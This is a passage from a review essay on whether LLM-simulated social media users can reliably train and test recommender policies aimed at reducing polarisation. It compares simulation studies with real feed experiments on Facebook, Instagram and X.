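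They conclude that the problems may lie in the structure of social media, where people repost what provokes them and the reposts determine whom others follow, and that changing the algorithm may not be enough. This conclusion is a serious challenge to the proposal, but the experiment only partly supports it. They describe the interventions as upper bounds on what a platform could achieve, yet the four that changed the ranking affected only the half of the feed that came from strangers. Their version of bridging used a classifier to find constructive posts, whereas Community Notes looks for approval from both sides. A trained policy could also combine changes, such as chronological order to spread attention and a penalty to limit the advantage of partisan users.

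The agents' partisanship also came from the survey and never changed, so the experiment shows who connects with whom and who gets attention, but not whether a feed makes anyone more or less extreme. Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge that the model leaves out user experience and that they could explore only a limited number of settings because each run took several hours. They ran seven versions five times each, for a total of 35 runs, while reinforcement learning might need thousands.

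*Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* simulates agents whose opinions can change. The agents discussed remote work for 200 steps, with one agent posting at each step. The recommender either added permanent links between agents before the discussion began or showed each post to four extra agents. It selected these links or extra readers by shared connections alone or by both shared connections and similar opinions. The final variance of opinion was 0.64 without recommendation and between 0.05 and 0.12 higher with it.

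Part of that increase came from the extra posts that agents with recommendations saw. These agents reached the baseline's total number of posts after an average of 113 of the 200 steps, and when the researchers stopped each run at that total, the increase shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08. A platform that only reordered its feed might have less influence than the headline result suggests. The largest numbers of recommendations sometimes produced less polarisation than moderate numbers, perhaps because they brought in more people who disagreed. The agents had no memory of earlier posts, so the experiment provides little evidence about slow persuasion.

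Studies of shopping and films use larger populations but measure something narrower. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared two traditional recommenders, which score each product, with two generative ones, which produce a product's code piece by piece, as a language model produces a sentence. They ran 5,000 agents on office products and 20,000 on toys for 15 cycles, retraining every recommender after each cycle. With one model call per choice, the toy simulation needed 300,000 calls per recommender, not counting updates to the agents' profiles.

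The generative recommenders generally kept each user's recommendations more varied and made different users' recommendations converge more slowly. Larger models preserved more variety than smaller ones. Repeated retraining still narrowed the range of codes that the generative systems produced. However, the agents had to choose one item from every list, so they could not lose interest or leave. The experiment also measured variety in toys, which is very different from variety in political opinions.

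The choice of measure can predetermine the result of such comparisons. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, simulated 200 users twice, first with instructions to explore unfamiliar items and then with instructions to rely on the recommender. Their measure divides the variety of items shown in the first run by the variety shown in the second. They report that mixing a few random items into the recommendations did not help users escape. But this ratio can stay the same even when everyone's feed becomes more varied. If users see six categories in the first run and four in the second, the ratio is 1.5, and it is still 1.5 if random items raise these numbers to nine and six. A policy trained to maximise the ratio could even raise it by showing less variety to users who rely on the recommender.

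### Misinformation seen and conspiracies believed

None of these studies measures conspiracy belief. PolicySim comes nearest, because its reward depends on whether a user is "misinformed", but the result it reports is how far one false claim spread. The researchers did not ask the agents whether they believed it.

Yang and colleagues used their million-agent run on OASIS to study misinformation about health, technology, entertainment and education. They had the same influential agent post a true and a false story on each topic, then counted later posts with similar vocabulary. The false story led to more posts on all four topics. But a post that debunks a false story shares much of its vocabulary, so the count doesn't separate belief from mockery or correction. In another OASIS experiment, they measured how strongly agents' comments disagreed with false statements. This measure is closer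 to belief, although people often accept or reject a claim without commenting on it.

Simulation makes it easy to obtain a better measure, the change in conspiracy belief under a policy and under a baseline. In a test of group polarisation, OASIS asked 196 agents every ten steps what a fictional writer should do about a risky career decision. The same method could be used to ask about the moon landing. A survey of a thousand agents takes a thousand model calls and can be repeated without survey fatigue, so a simulator could calculate both changes after every round.

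Simulated users' answers about their beliefs would be harder to interpret. Developers train language models to reject well-known falsehoods, so an agent might deny that the moon landing was faked whatever its feed contained. If the profile says that the user believes it was faked, the agent may keep saying so whatever its feed contains, because the instruction is still in the prompt. In the OASIS test, agents moved further towards extreme advice when the researchers used a version of the model without its safety training. A recommendation policy that appeared to reduce conspiracy belief might only have led the model to drop its assigned role.

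## How closely simulated users match real people

A policy trained on simulated users will help real people only if those users respond to a feed much as real people do. Researchers check this mostly with four tests, some far more demanding than others.

| Test | What the simulator has to reproduce |
|---|---|
| Action | What one person does next on a given screen |
| Population | How a whole group behaves under the present policy, including how much its members differ |
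| Effect | How behaviour or opinion changes when the policy changes |
| Long-run | How that change develops over months |

A simulator can predict individual users' actions well but get the population's overall behaviour wrong. Suppose 30 per cent of users click on a news story. A simulator that predicts "no click" for everybody is right 70 per cent of the time, while one that makes a random 30 per cent of users click is right 58 per cent of the time. The first simulator is more accurate about individual actions, but its users never click on the story, whereas the second reproduces the real click rate.

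A user model that matches a population can still predict the wrong effect when a policy changes. If news sits near the bottom of everyone's feed and gets few clicks, the cause could be its position or a lack of interest. Models based on either explanation fit the records equally well, and their predictions differ only when a policy moves the news to the top. Even a model that predicts the first week correctly may be wrong about later months, because people may get into the habit of reading news or get tired of it.

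Training depends on how well simulated users do on the effect and long-run tests. A learning algorithm compares the scores of different policies, so an error that adds the same amount to every score does no harm. But an error in the predicted effect of changing the feed can make training favor a worse policy. Long-run accuracy matters because, with a long horizon, most of the reward comes from later effects.

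### Predicting the next action

Simulators have improved most on the action test. In *AlignUSER*, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter language model on records of real sessions. The model first learned to predict which page follows each action on a website. Then, for each step of a real session, the researchers generated three alternatives to the user's action and had the model explain why the user's choice suited that user better. They trained the model to produce the explanation and the real choice together.

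AlignUSER predicted the exact next action in records of online shopping, down to the right product or button, 51 per cent of the time. A version with extra memory and reasoning steps reached 53 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the best earlier simulator. Its sessions were also close in length to those of real people, at 5.1 pages against 5.3.

In *Mirroring Users*, Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025) tuned a smaller model on feedback from recommendation platforms. The model had to pick which of five items a real user had chosen, so guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. Across seven datasets of films, books, games and other products, tuning raised accuracy from 22.7 to 55.0 per cent. On news, accuracy rose less, from 19.9 to 34.0 per cent.

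News matters most for polarisation, and it was also the most realistic test because only the news data recorded which items the platform had shown. For the other datasets, the researchers had to make up the four alternatives, some at random, which probably made the real choice easier to spot. GPT-5, a much larger model, did no better on news, scoring 33.2 per cent.

Wei and colleagues also discarded every training example in which none of the model's generated lines of reasoning led to the user's actual choice. This removes accidental clicks, but also people whose choices are hard for a language model to explain, so the simulated users may be more predictable than real ones.

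They then added simulated choices to the training data of ordinary recommenders, which made the recommenders more accurate. For one recommender, the share of relevant films that appeared in its top five suggestions rose from 5.2 to 6.1 per cent. But adding choices from the untuned model, which picked films barely better than chance, also raised the share, to 5.6 per cent. Improved accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the simulated users resemble people.

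Some researchers judge simulated users by whether their sessions look human, without comparing those sessions with real actions. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) criticises many studies for relying on such plausibility judgements or on aggregate statistics, which don't show whether a model reproduces what individuals do. Bougie and colleagues report both plausibility and accuracy against real actions. Another language model rated AlignUSER's plausibility at 4.53 out of 5 on film data, compared with 4.41 for the best earlier simulator. On the shopping data, exact accuracy more than doubled, so the plausibility scores seem to be a coarse measure.

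### Too little variety

LLM agents tend to resemble one another more than people do. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared people's and language models' answers to an open-ended survey question about how drone operators should handle personal data. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the average similarity between two answers was 0.535 for the models and 0.347 for the people. A typical model answer mentioned four themes and a typical human answer only one, but people were nearly three times as likely to want their data deleted.

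A language model can answer consistently without matching the people it simulates, so asking it the same questions again does not reveal the mismatch. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), language models answered surveys in the role of security professionals. Each model gave much the same answers every time, but the models disagreed with one another and with the real professionals. The simulated answers also varied less than the professionals' answers and clustered around the middle of the scale.

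A simulator meant for polarisation has to measure the variance of opinions, so it is a serious fault if simulated opinions vary less than real ones. If real opinions have a standard deviation of 0.5 and simulated ones only 0.25, the variance falls from 0.25 to about 0.06. A policy limited to a variance of 0.22 would then meet the limit without doing anything. It would also have few users with extreme views to learn from, and their reactions matter most.

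Simulated users err in more than one direction. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) cites studies in which agents discussing an issue drifted towards consensus when people on social media would have kept arguing. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) cites evidence that language models prefer contacts similar to themselves more strongly than people do. A simulated society could therefore be too agreeable and too segregated at once, and a designer could not correct both errors just by raising or lowering polarisation.

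Simulated users match real people more closely when they have richer profiles. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) studied attitudes to retirement and found more variety among agents given a real person's other survey answers than among agents given only demographic details. Only the agents with survey answers reproduced the more complicated ways personal characteristics combine. A platform would need to survey many of its users to build such profiles, but this would take much less work than surveying them after every change of policy.

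Agents also respond to details that people ignore. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites a study in which language models changed their survey answers after wording changes that do not affect people's answers, and *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) cites similar evidence about the order and labels of the options. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) describes systematic differences in output between prompts that mean the same thing, and proposes a statistical test that is robust to changes in wording.

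Such a test is suited to comparing two finished designs. Training is harder to protect because the feed is part of the simulated user's prompt, so the recommender policy chooses some of the words that the language model reads. Over thousands of rounds of training, the policy could learn to favour phrasings that sway the model but would not sway a person.

### Realistic users, wrong effects

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Zonghan Li, 2026) tests whether simulated answers that more closely resemble real ones also predict the effects of interventions more accurately. Three language models simulated an experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries, and resemblance and accuracy were only weakly correlated. Choosing the model, prompt or target population that gave the most realistic answers sometimes made the predicted effects less accurate.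 Two further experiments, with 20,785 participants in total, showed the same pattern.

There is a similar gap between simulated and real users of recommenders. In *UserArena*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected 64,729 shopping sessions from a large Asian e-commerce platform and the result of a real A/B test of two ranking policies. They ran the same policies on simulated shoppers and compared the simulated difference in click rate with the real one. Their simulator, OPTD, learned from a "teacher" model that had a summary of what the shopper wanted over the whole session.

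| Simulator | Exact next action correct | Simulated effect as a share of the real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shop-R1 | 19% | 16% |
| AlignUSER, rebuilt on a smaller model | 25% | 2% |
| STA | 29% | 30% |
| Customer-R1 | 31% | 19% |
| OPTD | 32% | 71% |
| GPT-6-Sol | not reported | 158% |
| GPT-6-Luna | not reported | 215% |

Customer-R1 and OPTD predicted single actions almost equally well, but OPTD reproduced nearly four times as much of the effect. AlignUSER predicted actions better than Shop-R1 did but reproduced almost none of the effect. AlignUSER might have done better on its original model, which had four times as many parameters as the one tested. Using a more capable model is not enough either, since two versions of GPT-6 exaggerated the effect by 58 and 115 per cent.

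The comparison covers only one pair of policies, so OPTD's lead may not hold for others. It also concerns clicks on products. Still, it is the right kind of test, and a platform with records of several hundred past A/B tests could repeat it on each one.

Researchers without access to a platform can check simulated users against established findings about human behaviour. For example, *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) varies how much information a simulated feed contains and what behaviour seems normal there, then checks whether the simulated users respond as communication theory predicts.

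### A simulated news experiment

The most detailed comparison of simulated and real social media users comes from *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, by Lucen Li and colleagues. They wanted to know which changes to a feed would get people to engage with reliable news. They generated 15,000 agents on the OASIS platform and kept the 13,835 that took at least one action. Each agent had a name, age, gender and level of education, and ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

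At each of 20 steps, an agent received a feed of 40 real posts from X in a single prompt, and could like, comment, repost or follow. The researchers randomly assigned each agent to one of five conditions. The control group saw an unmodified feed. One group had two randomly chosen posts replaced with news, and another had four replaced. A fourth group saw two added news posts in the first and third positions. The last group saw two added news posts under the name of a celebrity, such as Taylor Swift or LeBron James.

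| Condition | News as a share of posts shown | News as a share of engagement | News engagements per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.03 |
| Two news posts added | 6.2% | 7.6% | 0.23 |
| Four news posts added | 11.2% | 12.0% | 0.36 |
| Two added under a celebrity's name | 6.2% | 15.0% | 0.35 |
| Two added and moved to the top | 6.2% | 40.8% | 1.62 |

Moving two posts to the top had a far larger effect than adding two more. The conditions ranked in much the same order for agents of every age, gender and level of education. Lucen Li and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but it could also mean that a short profile hardly affects how an agent behaves.

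To check their simulated results against real people, Lucen Li and colleagues used a field experiment by Yu and colleagues (2024), who had nudged YouTube's algorithm into recommending more news. The share of news among the videos people watched rose by 16.3 percentage points. The simulated increases were smaller, at 6.6 points with two added posts and 11.0 with four, but the simulation also increased the share of news shown by less. Li and colleagues therefore divided each effect by the increase in the share of news shown.

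| | Increase in news shown | Increase in news engagement | Effect per point of dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on YouTube | 12.0 points | 16.3 points | 1.36 |
| Agents, two posts added | 4.9 points | 6.6 points | 1.33 |
| Agents, four posts added | 9.9 points | 11.0 points | 1.11 |

The simulation and the field experiment found effects in the same direction and with roughly the same efficiency, but of different raw sizes. This is encouraging, but the match in efficiency is weaker evidence than it appears, because a simulated user that picked posts at random would engage with news in proportion to the amount shown and so have an efficiency of exactly 1. The agents with four added posts scored 1.11, which is closer to that random user's score than to that of the people on YouTube.

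The score for people also depends on how one measures the dose, meaning the increase in recommended news. Yu and colleagues reported an increase of 8.7 points. Lucen Li and colleagues recalculated it as 12.0 points from the public data, so that the dose and the effect would cover the same users and days. That is reasonable, but with Yu and colleagues' figure people would score 1.87, well above either group of agents.

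Efficiency also fell as the simulated dose grew. If it kept falling at the same rate, it would be about 1.0 at the YouTube dose, and the simulation would predict a rise of 12 points, compared with 16 in people. The two studies also differ because one measured videos watched over two weeks and the other measured likes, comments, reposts and follows on a different platform. The researchers also knew the human result in advance, and two of them had worked on the YouTube experiment. They suggest a stronger test, in which a team publishes its simulated predictions before running the experiment on people.

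### What a policy would learn from the top of the feed

Lucen Li and colleagues found no comparable human study of moving news to the top against which to check the 40.8 per cent figure. There is also good reason to distrust its size, because 70 per cent of all engagement in the control group went to the first three posts. Agents engaged with 85 per cent of ordinary posts in first place, but only 0.7 per cent of posts in eleventh place or lower.

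The experiment mostly shows that these agents react to whichever post comes first. A post's content made little difference by comparison. Ordinary posts in first place received 0.99 actions each, and news posts that landed there by chance received about the same.

People, like the agent, pay more attention to the top of a feed, but for different reasons. A person gets bored and stops scrolling, whereas the agent receives all 40 posts at once, and language models are known to use some parts of a long input more than others. The researchers are cautious about the size of the effect.

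A trained policy could easily exploit how rarely the agents react to posts low in the feed. Suppose the reward penalises reactions to conspiracy posts, and a feed of 40 posts contains four of them. The policy can keep all four and move them below tenth place, where the agents would react to an average of about 0.03 of them per feed. In the simulator, the problem would seem to have almost disappeared. But a person who reads to the end and reacts to one post in twenty would still read all four and react to an average of 0.2 of them, about seven times as many as the agents.

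Designers can check for this fault before training by labeling each post with its place in the feed, shuffling the posts in the prompt, and seeing whether the agents follow the labels or the prompt order. They can also show posts one at a time and let the agent decide whether to continue, as the RecoWorld design does. With these changes, a policy could no longer gain an advantage from the prompt's layout alone, although the agents still wouldn't pay attention to posts the way people do.

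### Effects over months

None of these studies compares simulated and real effects over months. *UserArena* comes closest, following 5,768 shoppers over an average of ten sessions each. It uses their histories for a longer population test, checking whether simulated shoppers keep behaving like the real ones, but its A/B comparison doesn't track how an effect grows or fades. Bougie and colleagues say that AlignUSER handles sessions of a few dozen steps, and that social media feeds may require lasting memory and explicit long-term goals.

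The agents in the news experiment remembered only the last five steps, so an older post could affect them only through what they had done since. Nothing in the agents could accumulate, so a designer could run them for a simulated year and still see no slow persuasion.

Giving simulated users a longer memory makes it important to know how repetition affects them. People tend to find a claim more believable after seeing it several times, which matters a great deal for conspiracy content. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) reports that the effects of repetition in simulated social media depend on the language model. Two platforms that simulate users with different models could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether a year of conspiracy videos changes people's beliefs.

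Platforms that have kept some users on an old policy for several months could use that experiment to test a simulator's long-run predictions. They would build the simulator using only data from before the experiment, then compare its predictions with what happened. Trials that rerank real feeds and measure polarisation could provide further tests, although most are much shorter than the period the proposal covers.

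Even that would leave out effects that pass from person to person. In *Studying the societal impact of recommender systems using simulation*, Lucherini, Sun and colleagues argue that a platform and its users evolve together, so studies of real platforms usually capture a single moment and miss the feedback. They see this as a reason to simulate, which is fair, but it also means that the results are hardest to check where simulation is most needed.

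### Definitions that reverse the result

Researchers also need to agree on what a simulator should reproduce. In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) found little agreement in the older, hand-written simulations. They compared four papers on filter bubbles. Two attributed the bubbles to feedback between algorithms and users, and the other two to users' own preferences and behaviour. But the papers measured different things. One mainly measured how similar a user's successive choices were, another measured how much different users' choices overlapped, and a third measured changes within users and between men and women. The papers also used different items, algorithms and rules of behaviour, so nobody could tell which assumption had produced the disagreement.

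A small change in a definition can reverse a simulation's conclusion. Winecoff and colleagues tried to reproduce a simulation by Chaney and colleagues, which measured whether recommenders make similar users behave alike. The original code paired users by the algorithm's current estimate of their tastes. Winecoff's team at first paired them by their true tastes, which seems just as sensible and differed by only one line of code out of hundreds. Every recommender made users more alike than an ideal one would under the original pairing, but two common types made them less alike when users were paired by true tastes. Reproducing the main results of two published simulations took the team months, even though both papers described their methods in detail.

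This stems from confusion about what simulations are for. Winecoff and colleagues contrast two famous models. In the 1950s, US Army engineers built a working model of San Francisco Bay, adjusted it to match measurements from the real bay, and used it to test a proposed dam. The tests indicated that the dam would not improve the water supply and would do great ecological damage. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation does not resemble any real city. It shows that a single preference about neighbours is enough to divide a population, and the result is clear because the model is simple.

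Most simulations of recommenders are closer to Schelling's model, because their designers choose assumptions that isolate one mechanism. Training a policy for real users requires a simulation closer to the model of the bay, with each important assumption checked against measurements. A simulation that is excellent for studying a mechanism can therefore be useless for training such a policy.

*T-RECS* is the same group's practical response. They surveyed 15 simulation studies of recommenders and online networks and found that 12 had used software written from scratch. T-RECS offers a shared library of users, items, algorithms and measures, so researchers can change one assumption and keep the rest fixed. The group used it to reproduce two earlier studies. Shared software makes errors easier to find and results easier to compare, but it can't show that the simulated users behave like real people.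 If everyone adopted the same mistaken user model, their results would agree because they shared the mistake.

### When a correct ranking is enough

Defenders of simulation can accept much of this criticism and reply that a simulator only has to rank policies correctly. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes proposals to use language models to rank interventions rather than estimate effect sizes, because the models tend to overestimate effects, but it warns that the true ranking is coarser than the simulated one. A simulator may rank ten interventions from best to worst when it can only separate the good ones from the bad.

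The best evidence that simulated users can match real ones comes from YouTube Music. Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, simulated new users choosing their favourite artists from a list when they join. They trained the user model on records from an old policy, then predicted how a new policy would change the number of artists selected. The simulation predicted a rise of 1.4 per cent, and the real rise after launch was 1.2 per cent. An earlier live test with 134,000 users had indicated a fall of 0.8 per cent, with a wide margin of error.

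They then used the simulator to adjust a weight $\lambda$, which controls how widely the list covers different kinds of music. They tried three of the values in a large live test.

| $\lambda$ | Simulated change in selections | Real change in selections |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | +0.07% | -0.12% |
| 0.05 | +0.84% | +0.75% |
| 0.2 | +2.35% | +0.79% |

The simulator exaggerated the benefit of the highest value threefold but ranked the three policies correctly. When the researchers split the live test into three smaller ones, only one produced the same ranking. However, the margins of error were larger than the differences between the policies, and a random ranking of three policies has a one in six chance of being correct. The simulator ranked the policies incorrectly on the number of artists that users looked at.

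Hsu and colleagues give two conditions for trusting such results: the training data should cover a good variety of behaviour, and the new policy should not differ radically from the old ones. Both held here. The task was also short, involved one user at a time and had an outcome that the platform could count. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* and *AlignUSER* offer broader but less detailed support. Each reports that its simulator's results had a higher rank correlation with those of 55 past experiments on a food recommendation platform than its rivals' results did. The outcome was the number of pages visited, which does not show how well a simulator would rank policies by their effect on opinion.

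Ranking policies correctly on each outcome is also not enough when a reward combines the outcomes. In the earlier weighted-penalty example, policy B (58 minutes of use, variance 0.20) narrowly beat policy A (60 minutes, variance 0.25) when the reward was minutes minus 50 times the variance. Suppose the simulator correctly predicts that B is less polarising but predicts only half the difference, giving B a variance of 0.225. B's score falls to 46.75 and A wins with 47.5, even though the simulator ranked the two policies correctly on both engagement and polarisation. Correct rankings are not enough for a constraint either, because a policy's rank does not show whether it stays below the limit.

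The defence also assumes that the simulator exaggerates the effects of all policies about equally. The news experiment gives reason to doubt this, because agents that react mainly to the top of a feed will exaggerate the effect of any policy that reorders posts more than one that changes what the posts are. This bias might leave a ranking of several reordering policies intact, but it might distort a comparison between reordering and adding news.

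A correct ranking is therefore most useful when a platform has a few similar policies, judges them on one outcome at a time and tests the best ones on real people. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) recommends using simulation to pick candidates for such tests, but warns that success in simulation is no "carte blanche" for the real world. Reinforcement learning has a much stricter requirement, because the ranking has to hold for every policy tried during training.

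Live tests also miss some of the simulator's mistakes. Hsu and colleagues point out that a policy the simulator overrates will go to a live test and do worse than predicted, but a policy it underrates may never be tested. They recommend occasionally testing policies that look poor in simulation. For a platform trying to reduce polarisation, this would mean showing real people a feed that its own simulator predicts will do worse, which may be hard to justify to them.

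## Experiments and audits on real feeds

Researchers have changed the feeds of thousands of people and surveyed them afterwards, mostly in the United States around an election. A simulator that cannot reproduce these results is a poor guide to the effects of more ambitious changes. The results also give reason to doubt how much the proposal could achieve, because the largest changes in partisan feeling were only two or three degrees on a 100-degree scale.

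### What happened when feeds changed

In 2020 Meta and outside academics jointly ran experiments around the US presidential election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) replaced the usual ranking on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological feed. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) kept Facebook's ranking but moved posts from friends, pages or groups on the user's own side of politics further down the feed. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that Michael Wagner, who evaluated the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but thought Meta's influence over the agenda had limited the researchers' independence.

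Later teams worked without the platforms' cooperation. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid people to use either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one. Some participants had used the algorithmic feed before and others had not, so the team could measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and of turning it off.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Science*, 2025) presents a browser extension that reorders X's feed before the user sees it. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for partisan violence, and the extension moved posts with at least four of them. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) extended the technique to three platforms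 and five new rankings, three of which came from a competition among researchers.

| Experiment | Platform | People | Length | Change to the feed | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | About 23,000 and 21,000 | 3 months | Chronological order | No significant change in issue or affective polarisation |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Facebook, 2020 | 23,377 | 3 months | A third less exposure to like-minded sources | No measurable change on eight measures |
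| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm on | X, 2023 | 1,206 | 7 weeks | Chronological to algorithmic | Policy and news views 0.12 standard deviations more conservative; affective polarisation unchanged |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm off | X, 2023 | 3,759 | 7 weeks | Algorithmic to chronological | No significant change |
| Piccardi and colleagues, less hostility | X, 2024 | 727 | 7 days | 91% less exposure to hostile political posts | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party |
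| Piccardi and colleagues, more hostility | X, 2024 | 529 | 7 days | 23% more exposure to hostile political posts | 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25 | 9,386 | 6 months | More constructive posts or more news | Gap between ratings of own and other party 1.5 degrees smaller |

The last three rows measure slightly different things. Piccardi and colleagues report warmth towards the other party, while Stray and colleagues report the gap between a person's ratings of their own side and the other. That gap shrank partly because some participants felt cooler towards their own side. A policy rewarded for shrinking the gap could therefore succeed even if it made people like both sides less.

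Calmer feeds had little effect on how much people used the platforms. In the trial by Stray and colleagues, active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Even without the gain on X, a platform would have given up 0.57 minutes for 1.5 degrees, so a penalty of about 0.4 minutes per degree would make the new rankings worthwhile. The preprint by Piccardi and colleagues found no measurable effect on engagement, although The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people with calmer feeds spent slightly less time and gave fewer likes.

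Participants in the six-month trial reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, which the engagement figures did not reflect. This happened mostly under two of the rankings, one that added news and one that added posts contradicting stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans. A reward based only on minutes of use and polarisation would not have measured this effect.

### Why only some changes moved attitudes

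Part of the explanation is probably how much hostile content each trial removed. Political content made up about 7 per cent of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020, and Nyhan and colleagues moved posts by source, regardless of topic. Uncivil content fell only from 3.15 to 2.81 per cent of what participants saw. According to Iyer, the chronological feed cut uncivil content on Facebook by almost half, but this was still a very small change because such content made up only about 3 per cent of the feed. The chronological feed also raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds, which may have had the opposite effect.

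Piccardi and colleagues, by contrast, recruited people whose feeds were at least 5 per cent political. Hostile political posts made up 10.6 per cent of what these people saw, so removing nine tenths of them changed almost a tenth of the feed.

Adding news to a feed can also reduce affective polarisation, even without targeting toxic posts. In the trial by Stray and colleagues, polarisation fell by 0.044 standard deviations when the extension added news from reliable and politically varied outlets, up to 15 per cent of the feed. It fell by 0.042 under a ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones. Promoting constructive posts alone had no significant effect, but the difference between those two rankings was not statistically significant either, so the trial does not establish that demotion caused the reduction.

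The trials also disagree less than they seem to. Guess and colleagues wrote that their findings "rule out even modest effects", as quoted in the magazine Reason, but Stray and colleagues found an effect of only 0.027 standard deviations across all five rankings. Nyhan and colleagues' sample was large enough to detect a change in affective polarisation of about 0.02. Their main estimates, which are weighted so that the sample resembles Facebook's users, are less precise and rule out only effects larger than about 0.1, so an effect of 0.027 among those users remains possible.

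The positive result is not secure either. Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes and found significant effects on three. The effect on polarisation was significant only at the ordinary 5 per cent threshold. If a feed change affects nothing, ten independent tests at that threshold still have a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one significant result. The similar finding from Piccardi and colleagues makes chance a less likely explanation.

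Turning an algorithm off may be the wrong way to test its effects. Gauthier and colleagues moved some X users from the chronological feed to the algorithm. By the end, 11.7 per cent of them followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The new follows also changed the chronological feed, which contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than it would otherwise have done. Someone who later turns the algorithm off still follows those accounts, and so still sees much of the content.

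This explanation fits the null results on Facebook, where nearly everybody had used the algorithm for years. It is not certain, because participants had chosen their original feeds themselves, and the 24 per cent who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from the others in ways the survey did not measure. If a simulated user consists only of an opinion that follows the current feed, turning the algorithm off will reverse the effect of turning it on. To reproduce the asymmetry, a user model must include at least a list of followed accounts that remains after the algorithm is turned off.

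The X experiment also made average views on policy, the war in Ukraine and the investigations into Donald Trump more conservative, but it did not change affective polarisation. The average stance in *PolicySim* drifted in a similar way. A platform that penalised only affective polarisation would not detect such a shift in its real users.

### From weeks to years

A short trial gives the size of an effect on one date. Many different futures are consistent with it. Suppose that a calmer feed will eventually make people $\Delta$ degrees warmer towards the other party, and that each day closes a fraction $\eta$ of the remaining distance. The effect after $t$ days is

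$$\Delta\,\big(1-(1-\eta)^t\big)$$

The result of 2.1 degrees after seven days fits a quick, small effect and a slow, enormous one equally well.

| Distance closed per day | After 7 days | After 120 days | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.1 degrees | 2.1 degrees | 2.1 degrees |
| 1% | 2.1 degrees | 22 degrees | 31 degrees |

Longer trials can distinguish between these cases. The last survey by Stray and colleagues came roughly four months after their first rankings started, and the effect was much smaller than 22 degrees. Their rankings were different and worked only on desktop computers, but these differences alone are unlikely to have hidden a change of that size. The evidence so far favours effects that appear early and stay small.

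Stray and colleagues suspect they measured the full effect, since industry experience suggests that users had time to adjust. But beliefs may adjust more slowly than usage habits, particularly when the change works through new friendships or a gradual loss of trust.

Effects might also fade once the feed returns to normal. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people inside the feed during the experiment and again the day after it ended. Less hostile feeds made people less angry and less sad at the time, but the later survey found no significant difference in either emotion. People still felt warmer towards the other party after a day, but nobody knows whether that lasted a month.

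Platforms could collect much better evidence on long-run effects. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) describes how Twitter kept a random 1 per cent of its users on a chronological timeline as a control group. Researchers compared what appeared in their timelines with what other users saw, and showed that the algorithm amplified political content, especially from right-wing sources. Surveying such a group after several years would show how far their opinions had diverged from everyone else's, though both groups would still be living among people who used the algorithm.

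### What X's algorithm promotes

Engagement would probably remain part of any trained policy's reward, so it matters what kind of content engagement favours. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, *PNAS*, August 2026) compared the values expressed in posts that X promotes with the values its users say they hold. In September and October 2024, 715 American users installed an extension that collected posts from the accounts they followed and from X's "For You" feed. A language model labelled each post for 19 basic values, including tradition, security and caring. The researchers estimated how each value changed the chance that a post from a followed account would appear in the "For You" feed.

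People tended to follow accounts that shared their values. The correlation between a user's values and those in posts from followed accounts averaged 0.30. The correlation between a user's values and those the algorithm amplified was -0.15, so the algorithm tended to promote values the user cared about less. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (-0.23) than for Republicans (-0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive. The ranking most amplified posts about security, tradition and conforming to rules, and it made posts about caring and dependability less prominent.

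Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are responsible. The posts that participants liked and reposted generally matched their values, but the posts they replied to did not, at least among Democrats, presumably because people reply to argue. Code that Twitter released in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Replying angrily to a post could therefore lead the algorithm to show the user more posts that anger them.

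This mechanism is plausible, but the data behind it cover only 961 actions by 149 people. Replies made up 6.8 per cent of engagement, which would be about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues call for a causal test with a larger sample.

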